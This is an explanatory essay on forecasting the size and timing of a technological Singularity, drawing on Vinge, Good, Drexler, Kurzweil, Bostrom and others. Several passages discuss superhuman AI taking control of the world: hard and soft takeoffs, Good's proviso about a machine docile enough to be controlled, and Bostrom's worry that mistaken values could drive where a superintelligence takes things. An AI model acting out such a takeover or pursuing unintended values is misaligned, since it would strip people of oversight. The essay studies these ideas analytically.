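# How to judge how transformative a future technology would be, and how precisely its arrival can be dated

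## The two questions and where they came from

The technological Singularity is a proposed period in which technology, usually through superhuman intelligence, changes the world faster or more deeply than people can follow. A superhuman intelligence is a mind, either a machine or an enhanced person, that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. People who expect a Singularity tend to predict both how large the change will be (different in kind from the changes brought by the car or the telephone) and when it will come (by 2030, say, or within a generation).

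A claim about how transformative a technology would be needs different evidence from a claim about when it will arrive, and either can be true without the other. Someone can be right that a machine able to build nearly anything would upend the world economy, and still be wrong by a century about when it arrives. A phone company can date its next model to the month, even though that model will change very little. Physics and history can help us estimate what a technology would do if it existed. To estimate when it will arrive, we have to ask what obstacles remain and how fast people are removing them. People who are persuaded that a technology would be transformative can easily accept the predicted date without checking it.

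### Vinge's essay

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, made the best-known statement of both claims in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which he presented at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. He compared the change with the rise of human life on Earth.

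He named four routes to it:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users, as a single superhuman entity
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent
- biological improvement of the human intellect

Vinge's thirty-year forecast, made in 1993, ran to 2023. Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and the date of a "thirty years from now" forecast never arrives if people keep repeating it. So Vinge gave calendar years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In notes he added in 2003, included in the reprint in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he still thought the range reasonable. No mind of the kind he described had appeared by the end of 2023,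 though his outer date of 2030 has not yet passed.

The dates rested largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, on which the first three routes depend, but it was much less clear how far the hardware still had to go. Vinge reported on a workshop held in August 1992 by Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of supercomputers. A minority there felt that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every two years, for example, closing the smaller gap would take about 20 years and closing the larger one about 66. Parity would then arrive in 2012 or 2058,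 depending on how much computing the brain does, which nobody at the workshop knew. Vinge thought that if the larger figure was right, the Singularity might never come, because hardware progress would level off first.

Vinge based his case for the size of the change on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a design by letting animals live or die with it, which is slow. Humans can run the test in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that a mind running such simulations much faster still would leave humans about as far behind as humans have left the lower animals. This single precedent gives a reason to expect a large change, but no basis for calculating the year it would arrive.

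### Good's intelligence explosion

Vinge credited the idea of this runaway process to the British statistician I. J. Good, who set it out in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and there would be an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

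Muehlhauser's timeline of early arguments about AI risk, in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), traces the idea of an intelligence explosion back to a paper that Good wrote in 1959. It also cites Alan Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers".

Most of Good's argument is hard to fault, but it leaves out how long each round of redesign takes. If every round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into twice the length of the first, and "explosion" is the right word. If every round takes equally long and brings the same percentage gain, growth is exponential, like compound interest. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress can become very slow. Vinge assumed that the rounds would get shorter, since he saw "no reason" why still more intelligent entities would not follow on a still shorter time scale. Whether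 that holds depends on how hard design problems become as designs get better, which neither man had measured.

Vinge later called the transition to superhuman control a *hard takeoff* if it takes a few hundred hours and a *soft takeoff* if it takes decades, perhaps more than a century. The terms are now used more loosely, with a hard takeoff lasting anywhere from hours to months and a soft one from years to decades. Either kind could begin in 2030 or 2130, so the speed of a takeoff is a separate question from its date.

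The word "singularity" is older than Vinge's use of it. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity, and thought that without it there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". By his definition, a technology could transform every factory and hospital on Earth without bringing about a Singularity.

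### Molecular nanotechnology

In the 1980s and 1990s, the leading candidate for such a technology was molecular nanotechnology, proposed by the American engineer K. Eric Drexler. His main claim in *Engines of Creation* (1986) was that its impact would rival that of antibiotics, the Industrial Revolution and nuclear weapons, and he kept this claim in the updated edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006).

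Drexler calls all manufacturing so far "bulk technology". From flint chips to silicon chips, people have cut, heated, mixed and etched pieces of matter that each contain vast numbers of atoms. Chemists do make exact molecules, but by mixing ingredients in a solution, where the molecules collide at random. Unwanted reactions also occur, and they get worse as the product gets larger. In an open letter to the chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley (Drexler and Smalley, *Nanotechnology*), Drexler described molecular assemblers as proposed devices that instead guide chemical reactions "by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision". They are usually compared to an industrial robot arm that takes parts from a conveyor belt and puts each one where the plan calls for it, except that the parts are molecules.

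Two features of molecular manufacturing made advocates think of the Industrial Revolution, and the first was its generality. In *Looking Forward*, a 1991 book chapter from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler chaired, he and two co-authors asked readers to imagine an automated factory a million times smaller than usual and working a million times faster. They wrote that lasers, satellites and other advanced products had come "trickling out of factories", expensive at first and narrow in their uses, whereas molecular manufacturing would replace the factories. They pointed to the calculator, which had gone from a thousand-dollar desktop machine to something a child could carry and afford, and proposed an equally large change in everything else people make.

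The other feature is self-copying. If assemblers can build almost anything from common raw materials, they can build more assemblers, so their number can keep doubling. A review of the field by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, lists Drexler's proposed performance figures, which include assembling a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, a little less than three hours. If a one-kilogram factory could copy itself at that pace, and every copy did the same, one factory would become 256 within a day. Feedstock, energy and waste heat would all limit this growth, but the calculation explains why people who accepted the premise did not expect a gradual roll-out at high prices.

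All of this is reasoning about what assemblers would do once they existed. Advocates were much vaguer about the calendar, at least in some of their papers. Zyvex Labs, a company that promotes atomically precise manufacturing, calls it "an understatement" that the technology will transform the world more than semiconductors did, and then adds that this will not happen next week but "in years". The size gets a comparison that a reader can examine. The date gets a unit of time with no number in front of it. (Drexler and others did offer more definite forecasts, and those are now old enough to check.)

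### The debate of 1998

By the late 1990s Vinge's idea had a following. Robin Hanson, then a health-policy scholar at Berkeley and later known as an economist of the far future, thought that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine it properly. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explains that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version in particular. Thirteen did, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the novelists David Brin and Gregory Benford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Vinge replied to each of them. The discussion was then open to anyone on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change, from 6 to 20 September 1998.

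The invitees included Good, Drexler, Moravec, Marvin Minsky and Freeman Dyson, and also the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long, none of whom contributed a comment. Those who did mostly took the idea seriously already, so the exchange is a poor guide to what scientists in general thought in 1998. It is still a good source of objections, because the participants argued over whether a superhuman world would be beyond human understanding and how fast it would arrive, rather than whether the whole subject was silly. Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who expected enormous change themselves.

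Both of the original questions came up in *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), but Vinge gave no year when he reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued technical progress, and progress after it would be qualitatively harder to understand. Hanson remarked with some exasperation that Vinge's views on timing had turned out not to be part of his concept at all.

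### What it takes to give a date

A family asks a builder when its new kitchen will be ready, and the builder says about eight weeks. A more careful builder would give a 10 percent chance that it is ready by the end of week six, 50 percent by week eight, 80 percent by week twelve and 95 percent by week twenty, with a 5 percent chance that the firm goes bankrupt and never finishes. This forecast is a *probability distribution* over dates. Its *median date* is week eight, by which the builder thinks the kitchen is as likely as not to be ready.

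Forecasters like medians partly because a median can exist even when the event may never happen, whereas an average can't be calculated because no sensible number of weeks can stand for "never". But a median alone doesn't show how uncertain the date is. Another builder might also give a median of week eight, but with a 90 percent chance of finishing by week nine. A family planning a birthday dinner in week ten would want to know their builder's chance of finishing by then, as well as the median.

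The forecast also depends on what "ready" means. The builder may mean that the oven and the tap work, while the family means that the last cupboard door is on. An *operational definition* settles this by stating which observation would show that the event has happened, such as someone having cooked a hot meal in the room and washed up afterwards. Under that definition, the median might be week eight. If the test is the last cupboard door, the same builder, with the same crew and knowledge, might say week eleven.

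Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, so his median date fell before 2001. No one did, but the miss counts less against him if he meant 55 percent than if he meant 95. Vinge's range is harder to convert into probabilities. His surprise at a date before 2005 or after 2030 could mean he gave it one chance in ten or one in a hundred, and nothing in his essay indicates that the midpoint of the range was his median.

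Depending on the definition, the first assembler appeared billions of years ago, appeared in 2020, or has yet to be built. Drexler defined an assembler as a device that guides chemical reactions by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision. The ribosome, the structure in living cells that builds proteins link by link from genetic instructions, arguably fits, and ribosomes are billions of years old. If the device has to be artificial, one candidate comes from *A molecular assembler that produces polymers* (long chain molecules, such as those in plastics), a 2020 chemistry paper that repeats Drexler's definition in its introduction. Edge's *Molecular Manufacturing* describes the original vision as programmable devices that could put together an SUV, a sailboat or a spacecraft without human help, and nobody has built anything of the sort. Only this last kind of assembler would bring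 the industrial revolution that the advocates had in mind, so a forecaster who says "assemblers by 2040" has to say whether they mean this kind.

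## How advocates of the Singularity separate near-term from far-future change

People who expect a Singularity also expect much change before it, such as faster computers and better medicines. They need a way to tell this ordinary progress from the Singularity itself. Vinge, Bostrom and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil each separate the two at a different point, so they disagree about what to watch for as the Singularity gets closer.

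### Vinge: who does the inventing

Vinge considers change ordinary, however much of it there is, as long as human minds make the discoveries. Once greater-than-human minds make them, he expected "a throwing away of all the previous rules". The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling mocked the idea in a 2004 talk for the seminar series behind the Long Now Foundation's *The Singularity* (2004). He thought the "glut of technical riches" Vinge expected without superhuman intelligence sounded like a great description of the present.

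The line is only as clear as the idea of a greater mind. In the 1998 discussion, Damien Sullivan argued that companies and markets had already crossed it. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet Boeing builds them, so an organisation can make things too complex for any one person to grasp. Vinge had some sympathy for this view. One of his own scenarios came from Gregory Stock's book *Metaman*, in which people and their machines together form a planet-wide organism, and he recalled someone at a 1982 AI conference who thought this had happened centuries ago. A defender of Vinge could answer that a company still thinks with human brains at human speed, which a superhuman machine would not.

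For planning purposes, Vinge sorted the possible futures into no Singularity (or none that anyone could recognise), a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, added that a hard takeoff might last less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors, whereas a soft takeoff would last years, and people might still be arguing afterwards about when it began and ended. So even by Vinge's account, only a hard takeoff would clearly separate near-term from far-future change.

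On 15 September 1998 he ranked the scenarios by likelihood, while calling it "really foolish" to bet:

1. a very hard takeoff, starting in a network of many small computers
2. no Singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity
3. a tie between intelligence amplification, in which technology makes people themselves superhumanly intelligent, and the Metaman scenario, which he expected to be gentle

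Vinge attached no probabilities to his ranking, so the order can mislead. Suppose he gave the hard takeoff 30 percent, no Singularity 25 percent, and the two tied scenarios 20 percent each. If both tied scenarios turned out to be slow, a soft takeoff would be more likely than a hard one, at 40 percent against 30, even though the hard takeoff tops the list. Vinge thought that amplification might develop slowly and then explode, so it's hard to classify as a soft or hard takeoff.

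### The signs he said to watch for

To work out what his second scenario would look like, Vinge half-jokingly proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" (Moore's law is the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip). Under Murphy's Counterpoint, the most that software can achieve rises only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each doubling of hardware power adds the same amount. If a thousandfold improvement in hardware took software from 10 to 20 on some scale, the next thousandfold improvement would take it only to 30. Vinge said that he wasn't claiming this was true, and that he had no such scale.

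*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) describes a scenario in which ambitious software projects fail so badly that buyers stop wanting faster chips. Manufacturers then slow down, and Moore's law ends even though physics would allow it to continue. That would be easy to observe, but by 2025 demand had risen instead, and AI companies were buying advanced chips about as fast as the industry could make them.

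In 1998 he also named some signs that the world was heading for the Singularity, including a change in how people build large software systems. He would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if programmers went on specifying exactly what their systems do. But he thought the Singularity was likely if they turned to unpredictable, "biological" methods, and that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might then be best described in animal terms.

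This came true more or less on time. Neural networks, which loosely imitate brain cells, became the standard method for image recognition after 2012, and today's language models are neural networks too. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, rather than writing the model's rules themselves, so they have to study the result to find out how it works. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one such study as an account of a language model's "biology". But the change of method is weaker evidence than Vinge hoped. He feared that conventional software would reach a limit. The new methods may have removed that obstacle, but trained systems could have a limit of their own, and we can't tell from the change how many years away the Singularity is.

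Another sign was that the most effective research groups would no longer suffer crippling shortages of scientists and engineers. Pay is a reasonable way to check, since employers don't bid up the price of something they have plenty of. In the summer of 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, was reportedly offering individual AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million, so at that point the shortage was severe. (It could still end quickly. AI tools might make the best researchers more valuable for a while before they make them unnecessary.)

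Measuring how much AI research AI systems do themselves would be more direct, but a laboratory's own figures for this would need careful reading. The share of code is the easiest thing to count. Suppose researchers spend 30 percent of their time writing code, and an AI system takes over all of it and does it instantly. The other 70 percent of their work takes as long as before, so they finish everything about 1.4 times as fast (1 divided by 0.7). The laboratory could truthfully report that AI writes all of its code while it still badly needed people who can choose experiments and interpret the results. Counting whole projects would be closer to what Vinge had in mind, but if a person picked the question, an AI ran the experiments and the person threw out half of them, someone has to judge who did the research, and the company making that judgement may also be selling the AI.

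Vinge's last sign was persistent technological unemployment, as opposed to jobs moving from one industry to another. Governments publish unemployment figures every month, but it takes years to show that a rise is persistent, and longer to show that technology, rather than a recession, caused it. The US rate stayed below 5 percent in 2025, which rules out mass unemployment from AI by then, though losses in a few occupations may not show up in a rate for the whole workforce.

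All of these signs take time to appear. They could give useful warning of a soft takeoff, but they are least useful for the scenario Vinge considered most likely, because a takeoff that lasts 100 hours and has no obvious precursors would be over before the next unemployment figures came out.

### Bostrom: nanotechnology without superintelligence

In the same discussion, Bostrom called superintelligence and nanotechnology the two most important technologies. By nanotechnology he meant mature molecular manufacturing with a nearly general assembler. With nanotechnology but no superintelligence, he expected very fast technological progress by the standards of the day but no Singularity, because the problems of designing complex machines or medical instruments would be huge. He guessed that it would take several years before nanotechnology made most things.

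This is a good answer to the calculation in which one self-copying factory becomes 256 within a day, because all 256 come from a single design. They could make enormous quantities of anything already designed, but they wouldn't shorten the years engineers need to design a new jet engine. Vinge agreed with Bostrom and went further, expecting tools and design problems to become so complex that progress as a whole would level off.

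Bostrom thought superintelligence without nanotechnology might still be a Singularity. Nobody would turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days, but important features of the world could change radically in a very short time.

If a new technology took over most manufacturing in "several years", the change would be faster than any industrial revolution so far, and about as fast as some of the takeoffs that Vinge calls soft. An economist looking only at factory output might not be able to tell such a change from a soft takeoff. Bostrom, like Vinge, distinguishes the two by whether something smarter than people is doing the designing.

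Bostrom and Vinge disagreed about whether nanotechnology depends on AI. Bostrom thought that either technology would fairly soon lead to the other. With nanotechnology, people could build computers more powerful than the brain. He suspected that methods like neural networks would then produce superintelligence within perhaps a few years, although he said there was no way of being sure. Failing that, people might scan human brains and run them as software. In his 2007 talk, Vinge said that general assemblers would need something like AI and would never arrive if AI failed. If he is right, anyone trying to date assemblers has to date AI first.

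### Kurzweil: the shape of the curve

Kurzweil (2005) argues in *The Singularity Is Near* that most people misjudge the future because they expect change to continue at the pace they have recently experienced, which he calls the "intuitive linear" view. He says technology instead grows exponentially. In his view, people overestimate what can happen in the short term because they leave out necessary details, and underestimate what can happen in the long term because they ignore exponential growth.

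He illustrates this with a man who owns a lake full of fish. Lily pads cover less than 1 percent of the water, so the man thinks it's safe to go on holiday. But the pads double every few days, and seven doublings multiply their area by 128. The man comes back a few weeks later to find the whole lake covered and the fish dead.

Kurzweil used the same reasoning in a debate about molecular manufacturing, where a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating machines of this kind would not appear for a hundred years. Kurzweil replied that a hundred years was a fair estimate at the present rate of progress. But he believed that the rate doubles every decade, so that a century of progress at the present rate would take only 25 years.

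The sum is slightly generous. If the rate after *t* years is 2^(*t*/10) times today's, the progress made in *T* years equals about 14.4 × (2^(*T*/10) − 1) years at today's rate, which reaches 100 when *T* is about 30. If the rate doubled every 20 years instead, the same work would take about 43 years, and at a constant rate it would take 100. So the two men could have agreed about how much work remained and still have differed by 70 years about the date. The 30-year estimate depends on whether the rate of progress really doubles every decade, and on whether anyone can measure the remaining work in "years of progress".

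Kurzweil makes the short-term error too. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, predicted that in fifty years there would be drugs that let people eat as much as they want without gaining weight. Kurzweil objected that researchers had already managed this in mice by blocking a gene, and wrote that drugs for people would be available in five to ten years. Ten years passed without such a drug, and the weight-loss drugs that have since become popular work mainly by reducing appetite. Turning a result in mice into an approved medicine involves many of the necessary details that Kurzweil himself says short-term forecasters leave out.

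He also says that the world is reaching the "knee of the curve", the stage at which exponential growth becomes noticeable. But an exponential curve has no knee, because the quantity doubles at the same interval throughout. If something doubles every decade, a plot of 50 years seems to bend upwards somewhere after year 30. On a plot of 100 years the same size, the first 50 look flat and the bend appears somewhere after year 70. Growth can reach a level that matters, as it does when the lily pads cover the lake, but the forecaster has to say what that level is and why it matters, because the shape of the curve doesn't show either.

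### Does distance change how people think?

Hanson offered a different explanation for why the far future seems so unlike the present. In his blog post *Near-Far Summary*, he drew on the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's *construal level theory*, in which people think about near things concretely and distant things abstractly. For example, a wedding a year away brings to mind love and smart clothes, but by the day before, guests are thinking about how to get from the hotel to the ceremony. Trope and Liberman also applied the theory to distant places, people unlike oneself and unlikely events.

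Hanson then listed what goes with each way of thinking, and LessWrong's *near far thinking* gives both lists. The far list includes global events, hypothetical events, things that follow a trend and "confident predictions". A forecast that the whole world will follow a smooth curve to a Singularity fits the far list fairly well.

The evidence on confidence is narrower than the list suggests. Nussbaum and colleagues (2006), in *Predicting the Near and Distant Future*, asked people how well they would do in tests in the near and more distant future. For the more distant tests, people ignored whether the questions would be multiple choice or open-ended, and relied on how much they thought they knew about the subject. They felt more confident about the distant future than the near future, but only when the outcome seemed to follow from abstract information like this. Greater confidence doesn't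 necessarily mean more errors, and predicting one's own score in a history test is very different from predicting the fate of civilisation.

The theory's basic claim, that distance makes people think more abstractly, is also in doubt. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, tested it on 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions. Their questionnaire offered two descriptions of the same action. Making a list, for example, is either "getting organized" or "writing things down". If the theory is right, people who imagine the action in the distant future should choose the more abstract description more often.

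The original experiment on time found a large effect of 0.92 standard deviations, while the replication found 0.08. If the scores follow a bell curve, the original result means that the average person in the distant-future group thinks more abstractly than about 82 percent of the near-future group. In the replication that falls to 53 percent, where 50 would mean no difference. Calderon and colleagues found no clear effect for distance in space or for likelihood. For social distance, the effect was the opposite of the one predicted until they corrected for some answers sounding more pleasant than others. *Does Temporal Distance Influence Abstraction?* (Sánchez and colleagues, 2021) reported an earlier large experiment that compared one day from now with one year and also found a much smaller effect than the original studies.

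In *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary on the 2026 replication, the theory's defenders blame its results on inattentive participants, poor translations and confusing instructions. They also present a reanalysis and a new experiment, both of which show an effect of distance in time. The effect may be real but easily disrupted. If so, it would be surprising if it shaped how whole groups of people think about the future.

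Hanson's argument depends most on the step from abstract thinking to confident predictions, and Calderon and colleagues deliberately did not study such further effects. Their work therefore doesn't refute the 2006 finding on confidence, but that finding has lost much of the theory that made it seem likely to apply elsewhere. If Hanson is right, Kurzweil should be less sure of his forecast, but that wouldn't refute the forecast, because people can be very sure of a long-range forecast and still set it too low.

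### Aaronson: possible but far away

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *The Singularity Is Far* (2008) just after reading Kurzweil's book. He accepted that superintelligent AI, molecular nanobots and brain uploading are compatible with the known laws of physics, and that humans might even have them in a century. He was not convinced that any of this was near, "where 'near' means before 2045, or even 2300".

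Aaronson's main reason came from his own field, where researchers can often state a problem clearly and still have no idea how to solve it. Fermat's Last Theorem was eventually proved, but before then even brilliant mathematicians couldn't say much of use about how far off the proof was. So when Aaronson considers a question like how to build a human-level AI, he looks for an easier question that somebody would have to answer first. He added that the further away a goal is, the more likely people are to discover some unexpected reason why it was the wrong goal. He also thought that progress in areas such as transport and energy had slowed. If forced to guess, he would have said that human-level AI needed "many more centuries or millennia".

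That guess doesn't follow from his main reason. If even the best mathematicians couldn't see how far they were from a proof, Aaronson couldn't see that AI was centuries away. Yudkowsky made this objection in the comments under the post. He wrote that flight and atomic energy looked fifty years off or impossible both when they were a century away and when they were five years away. The objection applies equally to anyone who is sure that AI is close, and Yudkowsky accepted this, saying that people have a "very poor ability to predict the timing one way or the other".

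Later events have counted against Aaronson's guess of slow progress over millennia, though not against his reasons for caution. Within fifteen years of that guess, computers could hold a long conversation on almost any subject. Aaronson went to work on AI safety at OpenAI in 2022.

### Whether the line is in the world

One way to tell whether a dividing line reflects a real change or only the observer's position in time is to check whether it moves when the observer does. For a forecaster in 2050, Vinge's line would be in the same place as it is for us, at the arrival of the first greater-than-human mind, whether that was still to come or long past. Bostrom's line would not move either, because it depends on what does the designing. Kurzweil's knee would move, since anyone plotting the same exponential up to 2050 would see the bend just before 2050. If construal level theory is right, people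 in 2050 would be thinking about 2100 in the vague and confident style.

Vinge and Bostrom describe a real difference between kinds of change, but "near" and "far" are poor names for it. A greater mind could arrive next year, or people could go on inventing things for another thousand years without one. The Singularity feels distant because it is hard to picture, but that isn't evidence about its date.

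## Unpredictability as the criterion

Vinge chose the first greater-than-human mind as his threshold partly because he thought that nobody living before it could predict what would come after it. In his 1993 essay, he suggested that science-fiction writers had noticed this first. Their job was to write specific stories about what technology might do, and more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, he said he called the event a singularity because things beyond it are "completely unknowable".

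One possible criterion is that a change is transformative if the people living before it can't foresee the world after it. This is appealing because it seems to give a sharp boundary, since people either can foresee that world or they can't. Size of effect is harder to use as a test, because technologies have effects of every size and it's hard to say how big a change must be before it counts as a different kind of change.

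But the criterion has to apply to broad features of the world. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon two months from now, but that doesn't make the rain transformative. It matters more if forecasters can't say who or what will run the world in 2060, or whether people will still work for a living.

### Unpredictability among the other meanings

In the 1998 *comments on Vinge's Singularity*, the Australian writer Damien Broderick reported that the futurist Anders Sandberg had found people using the word for three different things:

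- the *Transcension*, in which people become more than human and change into something completely different and unknowable
- the *Inflexion Point*, at which progress, having sped up along an S-shaped curve, starts to slow down
- the *Prediction Horizon* or Wall, a date beyond which events become too weird for us to foresee or make much sense of

An Inflexion Point might even make the future easier to predict. *An Overview of Models of Technological Singularity* (Sandberg, 2013) gives an equation for this kind of curve. Knowledge grows at a speed proportional to *X* × (*K* − *X*), where *X* is what people know and *K* is everything there is to know. If *K* is 100, the speed is proportional to 900 when people know 10, to 2,500 when they know 50, and to 900 again when they know 90. The Singularity would be the halfway point, and change would become slower and slower after it.

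The Transcension and the Prediction Horizon are easier to mix up. Broderick pointed out that the horizon is only a side effect of our ignorance, whereas the Transcension would change what people are. In principle, people could become more than human in exactly the way somebody had predicted.

Bostrom divided the idea of the Singularity differently, into three claims: *Verticality* (technology develops extremely fast), *Superintelligence* (someone creates superhuman AI) and *Unpredictability* (we can predict nothing beyond some point, except perhaps what follows directly from physics). He asked whether, if the first two came true but Unpredictability failed, we should say that there had been no Singularity or that there had been one and Vinge had described it wrongly. He called this a purely verbal question.

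Using unpredictability as the test of whether a change is transformative affects more than wording. Suppose that in 2060 a machine smarter than any person cures most diseases and redesigns most of industry within a year, and that a book published in 2030 had described all of this correctly. By the unpredictability test, the change would not be transformative because someone foresaw it, but few people who lived through it would agree.

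Some later definitions do not require unpredictability. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, the philosopher David Chalmers defines a singularity as an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a sceptical philosophy paper, defines it by a quantity whose accelerating growth leads to a discontinuity in human history. Under either definition, an event could be accurately predicted and still count as a singularity.

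### The goldfish argument

Vinge supported his claim with an analogy, in which superhuman minds would be to us as we are to goldfish. Written out in steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Goldfish can't understand people, because people are so much more intelligent.
2. Superhuman minds will be as far above people as people are above goldfish.
3. So people can't understand superhuman minds.
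4. Superhuman minds will determine what the world is like.
5. So people can't foresee what the world will be like.

Hanson objected that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem unable to think abstractly at all. He pointed out that theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between very restricted systems and general ones, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results. Humans have general language, so they already count as general systems. If Hanson is right, greater intelligence doesn't by itself make a mind incomprehensible to less intelligent ones. A more capable mind might know far more than we do, but we could still grasp its general nature if we knew enough about minds.

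He gave quantum computers as an example, since people had learned a lot about them after just a few years of serious study. He also made a point like Sullivan's about the Boeing 747, that groups understand things no single member does.

This is a good reply to the claim that superhuman minds would be incomprehensible in principle, but it doesn't show that forecasters could understand them in practice. A person with a pencil can carry out any single step that a computer performs. At one step per second, however, a billion steps would take nearly 32 years, while an ordinary processor does that many in about a second. Hanson also saw little reason to think that new concepts of mind "could not be explained to us", but a forecaster has to understand them beforehand, when there may be nobody to explain them. He thought people could develop such concepts for themselves, which is plausible, though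 they might not do so in time.

Hanson didn't think the future was clear. He accepted that new kinds of minds might thicken what he called the "fog of possibilities", but he saw no sharp horizon. The difference would show up in how a forecast widens. In a fog, someone forecasting the world's energy use might be right to within a few percent for next year, a factor of two for thirty years ahead and a factor of ten for a century ahead. If there were a wall, the range would jump to "anything at all" at some particular date. (Hanson also doubted that smarter minds would bring ever faster economic growth, which is a separate dispute.)

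### What insects can predict

Finney accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that we might never truly understand posthumans, but he argued that we could still predict some things about them. His analogy used insects instead of goldfish. An insect's instincts amount to a model of the world, and we can ask whether that model works when people are around. It makes little sense to ask whether the insect understands people, since it probably has no "understanding" in our sense.

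Finney thought that predicting the behavior of more intelligent beings worked fairly well. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, some of whom do try to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have done well around us without any idea of what we are thinking. So he expected that people could draw some simple conclusions about how posthumans will behave, even if their mental lives were far beyond ours.

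His examples are mostly of insects that did well. The Xerces blue, a butterfly of San Francisco's sand dunes, died out in the 1940s after the city spread over its habitat. Avoiding large animals is no protection against the kind of development that wiped it out. Fleas also had a long time to adapt to large animals. A forecaster of the Singularity has to work out in advance what the world will be like after it, and no insect had to do that for a world with humans in it.

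If we were to a superhuman mind as goldfish are to us, we would understand nothing; if we were like fleas, we would get by; and if we were like the Xerces blue, an extinct butterfly, we might be wiped out by something we never noticed. In a post to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky complained that "battling analogies" could not really settle anything. It is more useful to look for constraints that would apply to a superhuman mind however strange it was.

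### Goals, competition and physical limits

Bostrom thought that knowing a mind's goals could help people predict what it would bring about, even if they couldn't predict its individual actions. Someone playing against a strong chess program can't predict its next move. If they could, they would play as well as it does. They can still be nearly certain that it will win, because they know its makers designed it to win. Bostrom similarly argued that a superintelligence would have the technology to make the world fit its values, so anyone who knew those values would know a good deal about where the world was heading.

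Bostrom expected a superintelligence to have its creators' values unless someone made a serious mistake, and he thought it would keep its fundamental values as it grew more intelligent. Intelligence alone wouldn't stop it from turning the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, though it's hard to see why anyone would build a superintelligence that wanted to. If only a few sets of values are plausible, the future has only a few possible outcomes. Bostrom called this the *track hypothesis*, because once events are on one of these tracks, they follow it to the end.

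He also thought that if several independent agents were competing, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. For example, an agent that wastes most of its resources will tend to lose ground to one that doesn't, whatever their goals.

Bostrom admitted that even if we knew a superintelligence wanted to maximise pleasure, we might be unable to work out which arrangement of matter would do it, or to imagine what it would feel like to live in it. He accepted that posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us in this last sense as we are to goldfish, but insisted that we could still predict many aspects of their behaviour.

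The weakest part of Bostrom's argument is its assumption about mistakes. A forecaster can predict the system's values by studying its builders if they succeed in giving it the values they intended. Otherwise, many more values are possible, and most of them may be ones nobody has thought of. The argument therefore gives useful predictions mainly when the project goes to plan.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who also commented in 1998, said that an event is predictable to some degree if we don't give every possible outcome the same probability. Nobody knew for certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in the 1996 American election, but it was reasonable to think it very likely. By this standard, the future would be totally unpredictable only if we had no reason to think any outcome more likely than another, and Nielsen thought it ridiculous to claim that.

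Physics already rules out some futures. A superhuman machine very probably couldn't send signals faster than light or build a device that copies unknown quantum states. Two groups of researchers showed in 1982 that such copying is impossible, using physics that was more than fifty years old. Nielsen conceded that such limits are arguably not the interesting ones, and he wasn't sure that anyone could say much about future social, political or economic institutions, which are what people usually want to know about.

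He also questioned whether superhuman machines would determine what the whole world is like. Humans are far more intelligent than bacteria but have not displaced them, partly because the two mostly don't compete for the same things. If machines took over only some areas of life, the others might stay as predictable as before.

### How far Vinge retreated

Earlier critics of the Singularity had usually doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one. Vinge found it interesting that the commentators of 1998 objected most often to the claim of unknowability. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition. He was prepared to defend a mild form of the claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress.

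He even described a superhuman that people could picture fairly easily. Its conscious part might be no deeper than a human's, but it would have extraordinarily good "intuition" because it would unconsciously coordinate vast amounts of information. Most of what goes on in human minds is unconscious too.

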